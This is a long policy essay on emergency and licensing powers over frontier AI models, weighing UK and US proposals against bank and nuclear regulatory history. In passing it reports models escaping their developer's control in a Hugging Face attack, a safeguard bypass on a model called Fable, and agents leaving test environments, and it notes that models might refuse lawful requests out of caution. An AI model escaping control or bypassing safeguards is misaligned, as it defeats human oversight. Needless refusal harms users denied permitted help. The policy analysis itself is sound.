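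By October 2026 the bill had reached the House of Lords, where Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed emergency powers over AI systems and data centres. He called the powers a "vital safety net". Neither amendment was law then.

Turning off a data centre is a blunt remedy, because the same site may also run services for hospitals, banks and shops. It also works only within Britain. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, says it would help if attackers were using British data centres or if a company were developing dangerously capable AI in Britain. It could not stop a model running in the United States, even one that British companies relied on. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, said in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that the country also needs to depend less on foreign technology firms. Civo would gain from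 such a policy, but the power would be limited to Britain regardless.

### Preparing for an emergency power

Gevao explains in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had proposed broader powers in September 2025. Under the proposal, the British government could demand information from AI companies in a crisis, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. These orders would apply to companies as well as buildings, so they could in principle cover a model hosted abroad but used by British customers, though enforcing them against a foreign developer might be difficult.

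The Centre treats these powers as only one part of preparedness. The government would also need to learn about threats in advance, require sensible precautions, and practise its response with the leading companies. Developers would have to report serious incidents. The proposal follows Britain's approach to biological security and applies a lesson of the Covid-19 pandemic, that governments should prepare for unlikely disasters. The Medicare breach, which caught Australian officials unprepared, also supports this argument.

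Britain's government has been reluctant to legislate. ITPro reports that a new AI minister said regulation was possible only if AI put public safety at risk. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on November 30, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). If ministers wait for a clear threat to public safety before seeking emergency powers, Parliament may have to create those powers during the emergency.

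### What could prove that a harm is imminent?

A harm is normally considered imminent when it is about to happen. That test works well for a mine roof that has begun to crack, because there is still time to get the miners out. With AI, the last useful moment for an order may come much earlier. Suppose a model helps someone design a pathogen in March, and that person releases it in September. Blocking the model in March might have prevented the attack. By September the harm is imminent, but blocking the model would not stop the attack because the attacker already has the instructions.

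Cyberattacks can create the opposite difficulty, because an agent might break into a network and start causing damage within hours. The first clear evidence may therefore appear when the attack is already under way. If Commerce must first prepare a petition and persuade a judge, it may intervene too late even if everyone acts sensibly.

Officials could have several kinds of evidence, and each would leave something unproved:

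| Evidence | What it could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A test of dangerous abilities | The model can carry out a harmful task | Whether anyone will use it that way, and whether it would work outside the test |
| A way around the safeguards | Outsiders can reach a dangerous ability | Whether other models already offer the same help |
| Intelligence about a planned attack | Someone intends to cause harm soon | Whether the attacker needs this model |
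| An escape from a test environment | The developer has lost control at least once | Whether another escape would be much more harmful |
| Harm that has already occurred | The danger is real | Whether an order can still prevent more of it |

Intelligence about a planned attack is the best evidence of when the attack will happen, but an evaluator testing a model would rarely have it. Evaluators can measure what a model can do and how easily people get past its safeguards. Under Anthropic's draft, they would therefore be asked to report an imminent risk when most of their evidence could not show that the risk was imminent. Intelligence agencies might know more, but they might be unwilling to reveal their sources to a developer's lawyers.

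The Fable dispute shows how this might work in court. LawAI comments that whether the June order was wise depends on whom one believes about how serious the weakness was. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to show that the weakness was about to lead to a cyberattack above the casualty or damage threshold. Anthropic would have replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. On the public evidence, Commerce would probably have lost. That would have been the right result if the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic said, but if it was broader, officials might have been unable to act until someone used it.

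The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met the draft's trigger either. Models had escaped their developer's control, which is one of the three listed causes, but there were no reports of deaths or of damage near $1 billion. Commerce would have had to prove that a much worse escape was about to follow. The AI Kill Switch Act fits the case better because loss of control counts as an emergency under it, though whether it applied would depend on the agency's rules.

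A threshold based only on the size and timing of a harm can also produce odd results, because it ignores how likely the harm is. One model might have a 2 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people sometime in the next year, while another will almost certainly enable an attack that kills 60 people next week. The first has an expected toll of 2,000 deaths, more than 30 times that of the second, but only the second clearly meets a strict test of imminence. A legislature could instead require that the risk exist now, even if the harm would come later. Officials would then have to defend a probability estimate, possibly with little data.

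Another solution is to name warning signs in the statute. For example, officials could act if two independent testers reproduced a bypass that exposed a listed ability, or if an agent left its test environment and entered someone else's computers. Officials would have to prove that an event had happened, which is easier than proving that one is about to happen. Developers would also know in advance what could trigger intervention. But the list would miss dangers that nobody had thought of, and if it included every failed safety test, the emergency power would begin to resemble licensing.

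The law could also require stronger evidence for longer orders, as Rasser's timetable does. A claim that was still credible after 72 hours of checking would justify a temporary restriction, but extending it would require independent confirmation. Officials would sometimes restrict a safe model by mistake, and some of the harm would fall on customers such as Legion. A narrow first order would reduce that harm, particularly if most users kept access while the agency checked the evidence.

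## The case against special powers over AI developers

Most opponents of special powers accept that frontier models can be dangerous. They argue that a power to stop models would cause harm of its own and do little to reduce the danger, because rivals soon release equally capable models. They would have governments leave developers under general law, test new models by agreement, and spend more on protecting the hospitals, power grids and government offices that attackers might target.

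### Capture, politics and legal uncertainty

Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects that if an agency could decide when a model is safe enough to release, industry would capture the agency, politicians would use it for their own purposes, and companies would not know what the law required of them. Such an agency is usually compared to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. Londoño says the FDA could impose extra reviews on drugs for clearly political reasons, and expects an AI agency to treat unpopular companies the same way, which would hurt their employees and investors.

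The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) compares pre-approval to the rule that former national-security officials must submit their books to the government before publication. That rule is much narrower, yet it has caused years of disputes over delays and limits on legitimate speech.

The events of 2026 support the prediction about politics, since one court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. But officials used procurement law to retaliate, so the absence of an AI regulator did not protect the company. The prediction about capture depends on the record of other regulated industries.

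### What a delay costs

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that developers should release advanced models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replies with the history of propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and waited until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The essay cites estimates that delays in approving this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths each year. Officials have a reason to be slow, because the public blames them when an approved drug hurts someone but rarely notices the patients who die waiting.

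A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while an AI model may be out of date within 10 to 15 months. Dean Ball writes in *What Should Be Done*, a June essay in Hyperdimensional, that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. He adds that developers need to see large numbers of people using a model before they can improve its safeguards. Ball had earlier proposed, with Ramakrishnan, regulating companies instead of models.

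The reviews under discussion are much shorter than the FDA's. Rasser's would last 30 days, or 7 to 10 per cent of such a model's life. Customers can also keep using older models while they wait, as Anthropic's did in June, whereas a patient waiting for a drug may have no other treatment. The point about blame is harder to answer. An official would face angry questions in Congress for approving a model that later helped an attacker, but probably not for holding back a useful one for an extra month, so a 30-day review could easily grow longer.

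The delay might also achieve little. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) assumes that other leading developers are no more than a few months behind Anthropic, and that open models, which anyone can download, are less than a year behind. On that view, a ban only postpones the problem. A few months could still matter if software companies used them to repair the flaws a new model had found, but stopping the model does not by itself make them do so.

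### How established companies could steer safety rules

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, bases its objection on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained because their lawful competitors had to close. On this view, AI safety campaigners supply the moral argument, while the largest developers gain from rules that smaller competitors find expensive to follow, even if everyone involved is sincere.

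Large developers have a motive to capture these powers because they face strong competition. R Street cites research showing that the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Large developers also have an opportunity, because legislators depend on them to explain the technology and may adopt definitions that put most of the burden on others.

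Developers' behaviour in 2026 fits this theory only partly. Industry fears of licensing helped derail the May executive order, and Anthropic's October draft bill would have made blocking orders harder to obtain than its June proposal would have. A company that wanted to shut out rivals would be more likely to ask for demanding rules. R Street could reply that companies support rules they already meet and resist those that would constrain them. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test.

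The cost of compliance is also small compared with the billions of dollars a frontier developer spends on computing power. A law that covered only companies with very large research budgets would exempt start-ups. R Street's argument is therefore much stronger against broad rules for everyone who builds AI than against a power over a handful of companies.

R Street would rely on "private ordering", in which insurers, standards bodies and paid certifiers compete to offer rules and checks. The idea is that a careless certifier would lose its reputation and then its customers. R Street mentions credit-rating agencies as an example, but before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid those agencies to rate mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Developers would likewise pay their certifiers, and a hospital that someone might attack with a model's help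 would have no say in choosing them.

### Voluntary testing before release

In *Kicking the Tires*, a May article for Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, Ball and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier explain how testing by agreement could work without a new law. A developer with a significantly more capable model would give it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release. CAISI would run tests whose methods were public. If the results showed a threat to important computer systems, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If that agency's director then decided that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could use an existing fund to help governments and businesses find and fix their weaknesses.

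The scheme is meant to prepare possible victims, and the developer could still release the model on the planned date. A mistaken warning would therefore do far less harm than a mistaken blocking order, but the scheme offers no remedy when three weeks is too short to prepare.

Ball and Frazier think companies would agree to voluntary testing because none wants to be the one that skipped a government test before a wave of cyberattacks. They also expect a voluntary scheme to help companies avoid a compulsory one. That second motive depends on a believable threat of legislation, so voluntary testing might work less well if Congress promised never to make it compulsory.

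In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory vetting and considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for it to assess models systematically. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that developers released six models in a recent three-month period. At that rate, CAISI would often have had to test two at once. More money would let it do so, but would not stop a company from declining the test or releasing a model after a bad result.

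In practice, the administration's version was less voluntary than the one Ball and Frazier had described. They had considered three laws that might support compulsory vetting, including the Defense Production Act, and thought none suitable. They did not list export controls, which the Commerce Department used five weeks later. By the end of June, an essay in Hyperdimensional described the executive order as licensing in effect, with requirements unknown to everyone, including the administration. According to the same essay, CAISI's staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis, and senior officials had dismissed its new head within days. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

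Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly say that this was not their plan, since theirs had public tests and no penalties. But without a law, they cannot hold an administration to those terms. Ball now proposes that the government license private auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety plans. Certification could be compulsory, or the government could reward it with contracts or some protection from lawsuits. The essay discloses that Ball was about to join OpenAI, so Ball has a stake in the result.

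### Letting the industry regulate itself

Voluntary testing also leaves developers under pressure to release quickly. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, treats this as the central problem. If a company spends longer on testing, it releases later and loses customers. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for abandoning a safety guarantee, and OpenAI reduced its testing time. Rivals might break antitrust law if they agreed to slow down together.

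Thomas's solution comes from American finance. A stockbroking firm must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to trade securities. FINRA is a private body with more than 3,000 member firms and an industry-funded budget of $1.3 billion. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. For AI, Thomas would give this role to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that most major developers have already joined. The table shows how much of the work would still fall to the state.

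| | The industry body | The state |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Collects fees from its members | Congress decides which developers must join |
| Rules | Writes and updates them | A new agency approves, changes or suspends them |
| Enforcement | Audits developers, fines them and suspends models | Federal law makes the penalties binding, and the agency could sue if the body failed to act |
| Appeals | Hears the first appeal | The agency and then the federal courts hear later ones |
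| Cooperation between rivals | Sets the same standards for all members | Congress protects them from antitrust claims |

A developer whose model scored above a set level on a test of biological dangers would have to run further tests before release. If the results were inadequate, the industry body could block the model. Small changes to the rules, such as a new version of that test, could take effect at once, though the agency could later suspend them. Larger changes would go through public comment and take months.

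This is a standing power to block models, even though an industry body would use it first. In the September accord, by contrast, companies only made promises. No company has to join, and none can stop another's model, although Trump said that they were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

Thomas's plan has a clear advantage over direct regulation, because the people writing the tests would understand the models and earn market salaries. But every member company would have a seat on the board, so companies could influence decisions about their competitors. OpenAI's representative, for example, might help decide whether Google could release a model. Thomas would add independent directors. The SEC requires them to form a majority on such boards, so a board with a dozen member companies would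 need at least 13 of them.

Finance also shows what can go wrong. The 1994 "odd-eighths" scandal revealed that Nasdaq dealers had avoided quoting certain prices, which kept their profit margins high. The SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats for the public. Thomas argues that an agency could watch a dozen AI developers much more closely than 3,000 brokers. That should make it easier to catch one company cheating, but a dozen companies would also find it easier to agree on weak rules. To overrule them, the agency would need its own experts.

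### Would stopping a model restrict speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it happens. *Out of Control* argues that an approval process like the one for drugs sounds like a prior restraint when applied to tools that generate speech.

Mark and Scher first reply by distinguishing a model's training algorithms from its weights. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program. The courts protected the source code, which people can read and discuss, but the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version meant for machines. Mark and Scher think that training algorithms resemble source code, while weights resemble object code, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to express an idea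 to another person. But courts will probably protect what people write with a model, and a blocking order would limit that writing too. The Supreme Court had not settled these questions when Mark and Scher wrote in 2025.

If a court did find that an order restricted speech, its ruling would depend largely on the order's form. A flat ban on publishing something is a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A law that made some AI research secret would have to pass this test. The government failed it in 1971, when it tried to stop The New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a trial court did stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper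 published similar material.

Courts more readily accept administrative prior restraints such as licensing, but the law must set clear standards, officials must decide promptly, courts must be able to review the decision, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The June letter would do badly against these requirements because it gave no standard for adequate safeguards and came under a statute that restricts court review.

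The requirement that the government bear the burden of proof is a problem for licensing, which appeals partly because the company has to prove its model safe. A statute could satisfy both aims by requiring the developer to supply the evidence and the government to defend any refusal in court. The MONITOR Act would be safer from legal challenge if its final text did this.

Mark and Scher also distinguish rules by what they restrict. If safety tests apply regardless of a model's subject or opinions, the government needs to show only that they are substantially related to an important interest, and the tests may not need all the procedural safeguards. A rule against giving instructions for biological weapons concerns content, so it would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test few laws pass. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government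 forbid a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher take this as a sign that courts may accept restrictions based on future harm. They expect judges to accept the comparison more readily for biological weapons than for a model escaping human control.

Opponents reasonably reply that compulsory safety tests could change what models say about other subjects. Developers do not fully understand the side effects of training, and a cautious company might make its model refuse lawful requests to be sure of passing. The Cato Institute, discussing a bill that relied on independent verification organisations, worries that even voluntary standards could have this effect once auditors and purchasers insist on them. It suggests limiting companies' duties to a short list of catastrophic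 harms and making those duties content-neutral. If these limits would be enough, the First Amendment does not rule out a narrow law, though it is a reason to write one carefully.

### Strengthening society's defences instead

Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

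Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is the early internet, where malicious programs spread between computers and caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, building safer browsers and fixing software faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan would now give schools, hospitals and power grids similar help, including AI tools to find their weaknesses. They would also guard against biological attacks by having suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and by tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and whichever country the model came from.

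A policy of keeping dangerous models out of circulation depends on a single safeguard. For nuclear weapons, that safeguard is control of enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent, so Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments that choose this policy to need ever stronger controls. Governments might begin by restricting the most advanced models, then restrict open models and online access, and eventually decide what research anyone may publish.

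Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government. They ask for a stronger justification as more of these features are present, but do not reject every such measure. The June letter had all three features. A blocking order under a new statute would have the first two, but Congress would at least have approved the power openly.

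By November they had founded a research organisation with another researcher, Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" and call resilience the most neglected of them. That essay gives standing powers a lower priority but does not oppose them. The May essay is more hostile to licensing, which it treats as a step towards permanent government control over what people build and publish. But it considers voluntary tests a mild intervention and supports transparency and audits. Someone who accepted both essays could favour a permanent legal right to information from developers but still be very reluctant to let officials block a model.

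Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is hard to achieve in practice, because it requires legislators, agencies, companies and local bodies to work together for years, and the American government is not good at this. If hospitals will remain poorly protected for some time, a power to delay a dangerous model could give them time to prepare. Resilience also does less to address risks that arise inside a developer, such as AI systems speeding up AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously but think it is further off than many forecasts suggest. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

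### Can the government still stay out?

Londoño dislikes licensing but concludes that the White House's informal control of frontier AI is "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". An agency like the FDA must base its decisions on technical evidence about specific risks. Under a licensing law, officials would also have to publish their reasoning, and companies could appeal. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned of the supposed weakness in Fable from news reports. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and places clear limits on regulators.

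This comes from an opponent of licensing, so it is strong evidence that even people who distrust regulation now find doing nothing unattractive. Ball sees a parallel with cryptocurrency companies, which decided after the Biden administration's actions against them that clear rules were better than unpredictable force.

If Congress passes nothing, the Commerce Department will still be able to send export-control letters, and companies will still have reason to treat a White House request as an order. Keeping the government out would require a new law that removes those powers, or at least stops officials from using them against AI models on safety grounds. The president would have to sign a bill limiting some of his own authority, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

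Public opinion makes such a law less likely. Thomas reports that 80 per cent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety, even if this slows progress. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures allied with Trump's movement urged the president to make testing compulsory. Even if opponents of special powers got the law through Congress, a later Congress could repeal it soon after a serious attack, when those opponents would have the least influence over what replaced it.

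## Whether regulators act in time: banks and nuclear plants

Supporters of standing powers expect officials who watch an industry every day to act earlier and more sensibly than officials who must wait for an emergency. American bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have held standing powers for decades, and official inquiries have reconstructed how they used those powers before several serious failures. Because governments investigate disasters and seldom publish anything about a bank that its supervisors quietly put right, the inquiries are good evidence of why supervision fails but cannot show how often it works.

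### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent most of the money as fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent, meaning they owed more than they owned. Their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, had enforcement powers similar to those of bank regulators, but it left most insolvent thrifts open in the hope that rates would fall. Rates fell in 1983 and many thrifts became profitable again, but insolvent ones still held 35 per cent of the industry's assets.

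Deposit insurance made it expensive to delay closing a bankrupt thrift. Its customers had no reason to leave, because the government guaranteed their money. Its owners had nothing left to lose, so they could lend to risky property developments, keeping the profit if a project succeeded and leaving the insurance fund to pay if it failed. Congress had recently let thrifts make many more kinds of investment, and their total assets grew by 56 per cent in three years.

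The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and helped clean up after the savings and loan crisis. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* cites a national commission's estimate that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, and puts the eventual cost at about $160 billion. FDIC researchers later calculated a total of $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion. That total is still about six times the estimate for 1983, but delay does not explain the whole difference, because it also covers thrifts that became insolvent later, when property prices fell.

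The Board had several reasons to wait. Its insurance fund held only $6.3 billion, a quarter of what the closures would have cost, and the Reagan administration opposed spending public money on them. Until 1984 the Board generally had five enforcement lawyers, who pursued only the strongest cases and often compromised even in those.

The Board also loosened the rules it used to judge whether thrifts were solvent. It lowered the capital they needed, meaning the owners' money that absorbs losses, from 5 to 3 per cent of insured deposits, and then let them count doubtful items as capital. Because the Board based its enforcement on these official figures, it could no longer act against many thrifts that were plainly insolvent. At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts were insolvent when only tangible assets were counted, but only 71 were insolvent under the Board's rules.

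Mutual savings banks, which the FDIC insured, suffered from the same rise in interest rates. The FDIC also let some weak ones stay open, but it had the money to close others and was willing to restrict the rest, and its losses were far smaller. The two groups of lenders were not identical, but their regulators had similar legal powers, so the difference in results probably had more to do with the regulators' money, staff and political independence than with their powers.

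### Automatic steps tied to a bank's capital

In 1991 Congress took away much of the discretion that regulators had used to delay. Under a system called prompt corrective action, a regulator must take certain steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels. A leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, so a bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a ratio of 4 per cent. A risk-based ratio gives more weight to riskier assets. The table shows the levels that regulators set in 1992 for two of the main ratios.

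| Category | Risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The regulator must add stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or new directors |
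| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | The regulator must normally close the bank within 90 days |

The lowest category uses a stricter definition of capital that excludes items such as goodwill, which had made the thrifts' accounts look stronger than they were. Regulators can still postpone a closure, but they have to justify the delay.

Economists have found that the rules changed how banks behaved but did not end regulators' delays. In the Journal of Banking & Finance in 2001, Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found that banks raised their capital ratios after the reform without taking more credit risk to compensate. The 2008 financial crisis was a harder test of the rules. In the same journal in 2017, Rebel Cole and Lawrence White estimated that slow closures cost the insurance fund as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 per cent of the cost of the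 failures they studied.

The main weakness of triggers based on capital is that reported capital falls late. A bank reduces its reported capital when it recognises a loss, which may be long after it made the bad loan, and its managers have some choice over the timing. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on other signs of trouble, according to Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023).

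### Lehman Brothers and the power to wind down a firm

Officials had much weaker powers over Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets. Lehman was not an ordinary deposit-taking bank, so the FDIC could not take it over. The SEC, which regulates securities markets, oversaw the whole group only under a scheme that investment banks joined voluntarily. When Lehman ran out of money in September 2008, officials could look for a buyer, lend to it or leave it to the bankruptcy courts. It filed for bankruptcy on September 15, and the panic spread through world markets. Eleven days later the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and ended the scheme.

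In 2010 Congress created the orderly liquidation authority, which lets the FDIC take over a large financial firm and wind it down. For most firms, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend a takeover. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must then find that the firm is failing and that ordinary bankruptcy would seriously threaten financial stability. If the firm objects, a federal judge has 24 hours to decide whether the finding was arbitrary. If the judge does not rule in time, the takeover goes ahead.

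A judge must approve the use of this reserve power, which partly answers the objection that courts are too slow for an emergency. The judge can rule quickly because the question is narrow, but Anthropic's draft AI bill would require a judge to decide afresh whether a model was dangerous, which would be very hard to do in a day.

In 2011 the FDIC estimated that Lehman's ordinary creditors would have recovered 97 cents on the dollar under the new power. The estimate is favourable, comes from the agency that would have been in charge, and assumes that officials would have spent months inside the firm preparing. It is also uncertain how far the law constrained officials in 2008. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, the economist Laurence Ball argues that Lehman had enough collateral for the Federal Reserve to lend to it legally, and that political hostility to another bailout influenced the decision.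 Even if Ball is right, a rescue loan and bankruptcy were both poor choices, and officials had no legal way to close the firm in an orderly manner.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2023 supervisors had plenty of power over Silicon Valley Bank and still acted late. The bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, together about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on March 10, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $20 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

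The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review shows how much its supervisors already knew:

- From 2017 the bank repeatedly broke its own limits on interest-rate risk. Examiners noted weaknesses in 2020 and 2021 but issued no formal finding on this risk until November 2022.
- Between 2017 and 2020, scheduled hours of supervision fell by more than 40 per cent, although the bank was growing fast.
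- In November 2021 supervisors issued six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back. Staff doubted that they could lower its rating, because they had called it satisfactory in July.
- In August 2022 they downgraded the bank for the first time since 2017 and began drafting an informal agreement that would require repairs. More than seven months later they had still not delivered it.
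- When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

The Federal Reserve's board in Washington, which rates the regional offices that supervise banks, did not see the problem either. In 2022 it gave the San Francisco office its top mark for overseeing large banks and said the Silicon Valley Bank team had shown "superior ability", according to the Federal Reserve's chapter on supervision.

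The automatic rules of 1991 did not help, because the bank could leave the paper losses on many of its securities out of its official capital. Under the rules that applied before 2019, the bank would have reported $1.9 billion less capital. It would also have had to hold more assets it could quickly turn into cash, and in December 2022 it would have fallen about 9 per cent short of that requirement. An automatic trigger based on liquidity could therefore have forced action more than two months before the run. A bank that knew about such a trigger would probably have prepared for it, which would also have made a run less dangerous.

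Investigators disagree about why the supervisors hesitated. The Federal Reserve's reviewers reported that staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. In 2021 staff dropped a planned action over the bank's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not support it. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the Federal Reserve's inspector general put more blame on the staff and did not attribute their failings to a less assertive culture.

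A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors already had considerable tools but had been distracted from basic financial risks. The 31 open findings give this view some support. More than a dozen concerned computer systems, data or security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned how the bank modelled interest-rate risk. Supervisors can therefore find many real faults and still pay too little attention to the most important one.

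The Federal Reserve had also never issued enforceable standards for how banks are governed, though it had statutory authority to do so. According to Banking Dive, GAO said this may have delayed stronger action. GAO found that the procedures for moving from a warning to an order were often unclear. It has since asked Congress to consider requiring regulators to act on a bank's unsafe practices before its capital declines (GAO, 2024).

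Once the run began, officials acted quickly. On March 12, two days after closing the bank, they used an emergency exception to the normal insurance rules to protect all its depositors, including those with more than the insured amount. The emergency power worked fast because the FDIC already had legal control of the bank and staff who knew how to run one. But it only limited the damage from a failure that supervisors might have prevented a year earlier.

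### Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating American nuclear plant, much as the SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside AI companies. It can also order a plant to shut down, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) counts only one such enforcement order in the agency's first 28 years, issued after control-room staff fell asleep on duty.

In spring 2001 workers at a plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked similar plants to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March. In September NRC staff judged that the plant met only one of five safety principles,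 and in November they sent the commissioners a draft shutdown order. The company then offered to shut down by February 16 and take some precautions, and the NRC agreed.

After the plant shut down, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

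The NRC had calculated the risk of waiting, as follows:

- Chance of a cracked tube causing a serious loss of cooling water: 1 in 50 a year.
- Chance of core damage if that happened: 1 in 370.
- Added risk of core damage: 1/50 × 1/370, or about 1 in 18,500 a year.

The NRC's guidance at the time was generally to refuse any change to a plant that added a risk of more than 1 in 100,000 a year. The NRC estimated the added risk at more than five times that level, and GAO's consultants thought the true figure was even higher because the calculation ignored corrosion. NRC officials replied that the extra risk would last only seven weeks. No rule obliged the agency to act when its estimate exceeded the threshold.

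The NRC's inspector general investigated the decision, and Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, reproduces the criticisms in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. The inspector general concluded that the NRC delayed the shutdown in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of closing early. The agency also seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. Staff had accepted the company's precautions without fully understanding them or recording their reasons.

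Meserve and the other commissioners rejected most of this. They said safety came first and the relevant experts had unanimously agreed that the plant could run until February. The cracks in the tubes turned out to be within the range staff had predicted, and nobody at the NRC knew about the hole. The commissioners accepted only that staff should have documented the decision sooner and made sure they understood the precautions.

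GAO found no evidence in the NRC's records to confirm or refute the claim about money. The missing records are themselves a serious fault, since the agency took a year to send the company its written assessment. GAO agreed, however, that the standard of proof was too high. The NRC wanted direct proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown on that ground, but it could get that proof only by shutting the plant down.

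The commissioners were right that a seven-week delay did not cause corrosion that had developed over years. The more serious failure came earlier, when resident inspectors saw rust and boric acid on the lid and did not recognise the danger. The NRC also regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. Inspector General Bell (2004) notes in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that the NRC acknowledged an "institutional failure" in its work at the plant in 2000. French regulators had taken cracking more seriously and required thorough inspections of these tubes at every refuelling, so finding cracks there depended less on an inspector noticing something odd.

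The shutdown power still had some effect. With an order already drafted, the NRC got FirstEnergy to close the plant about six weeks earlier than the company had wanted. This supports the argument that a legal power makes requests more credible, though the company got most of the delay it asked for.

### When officials hesitated and when rules helped

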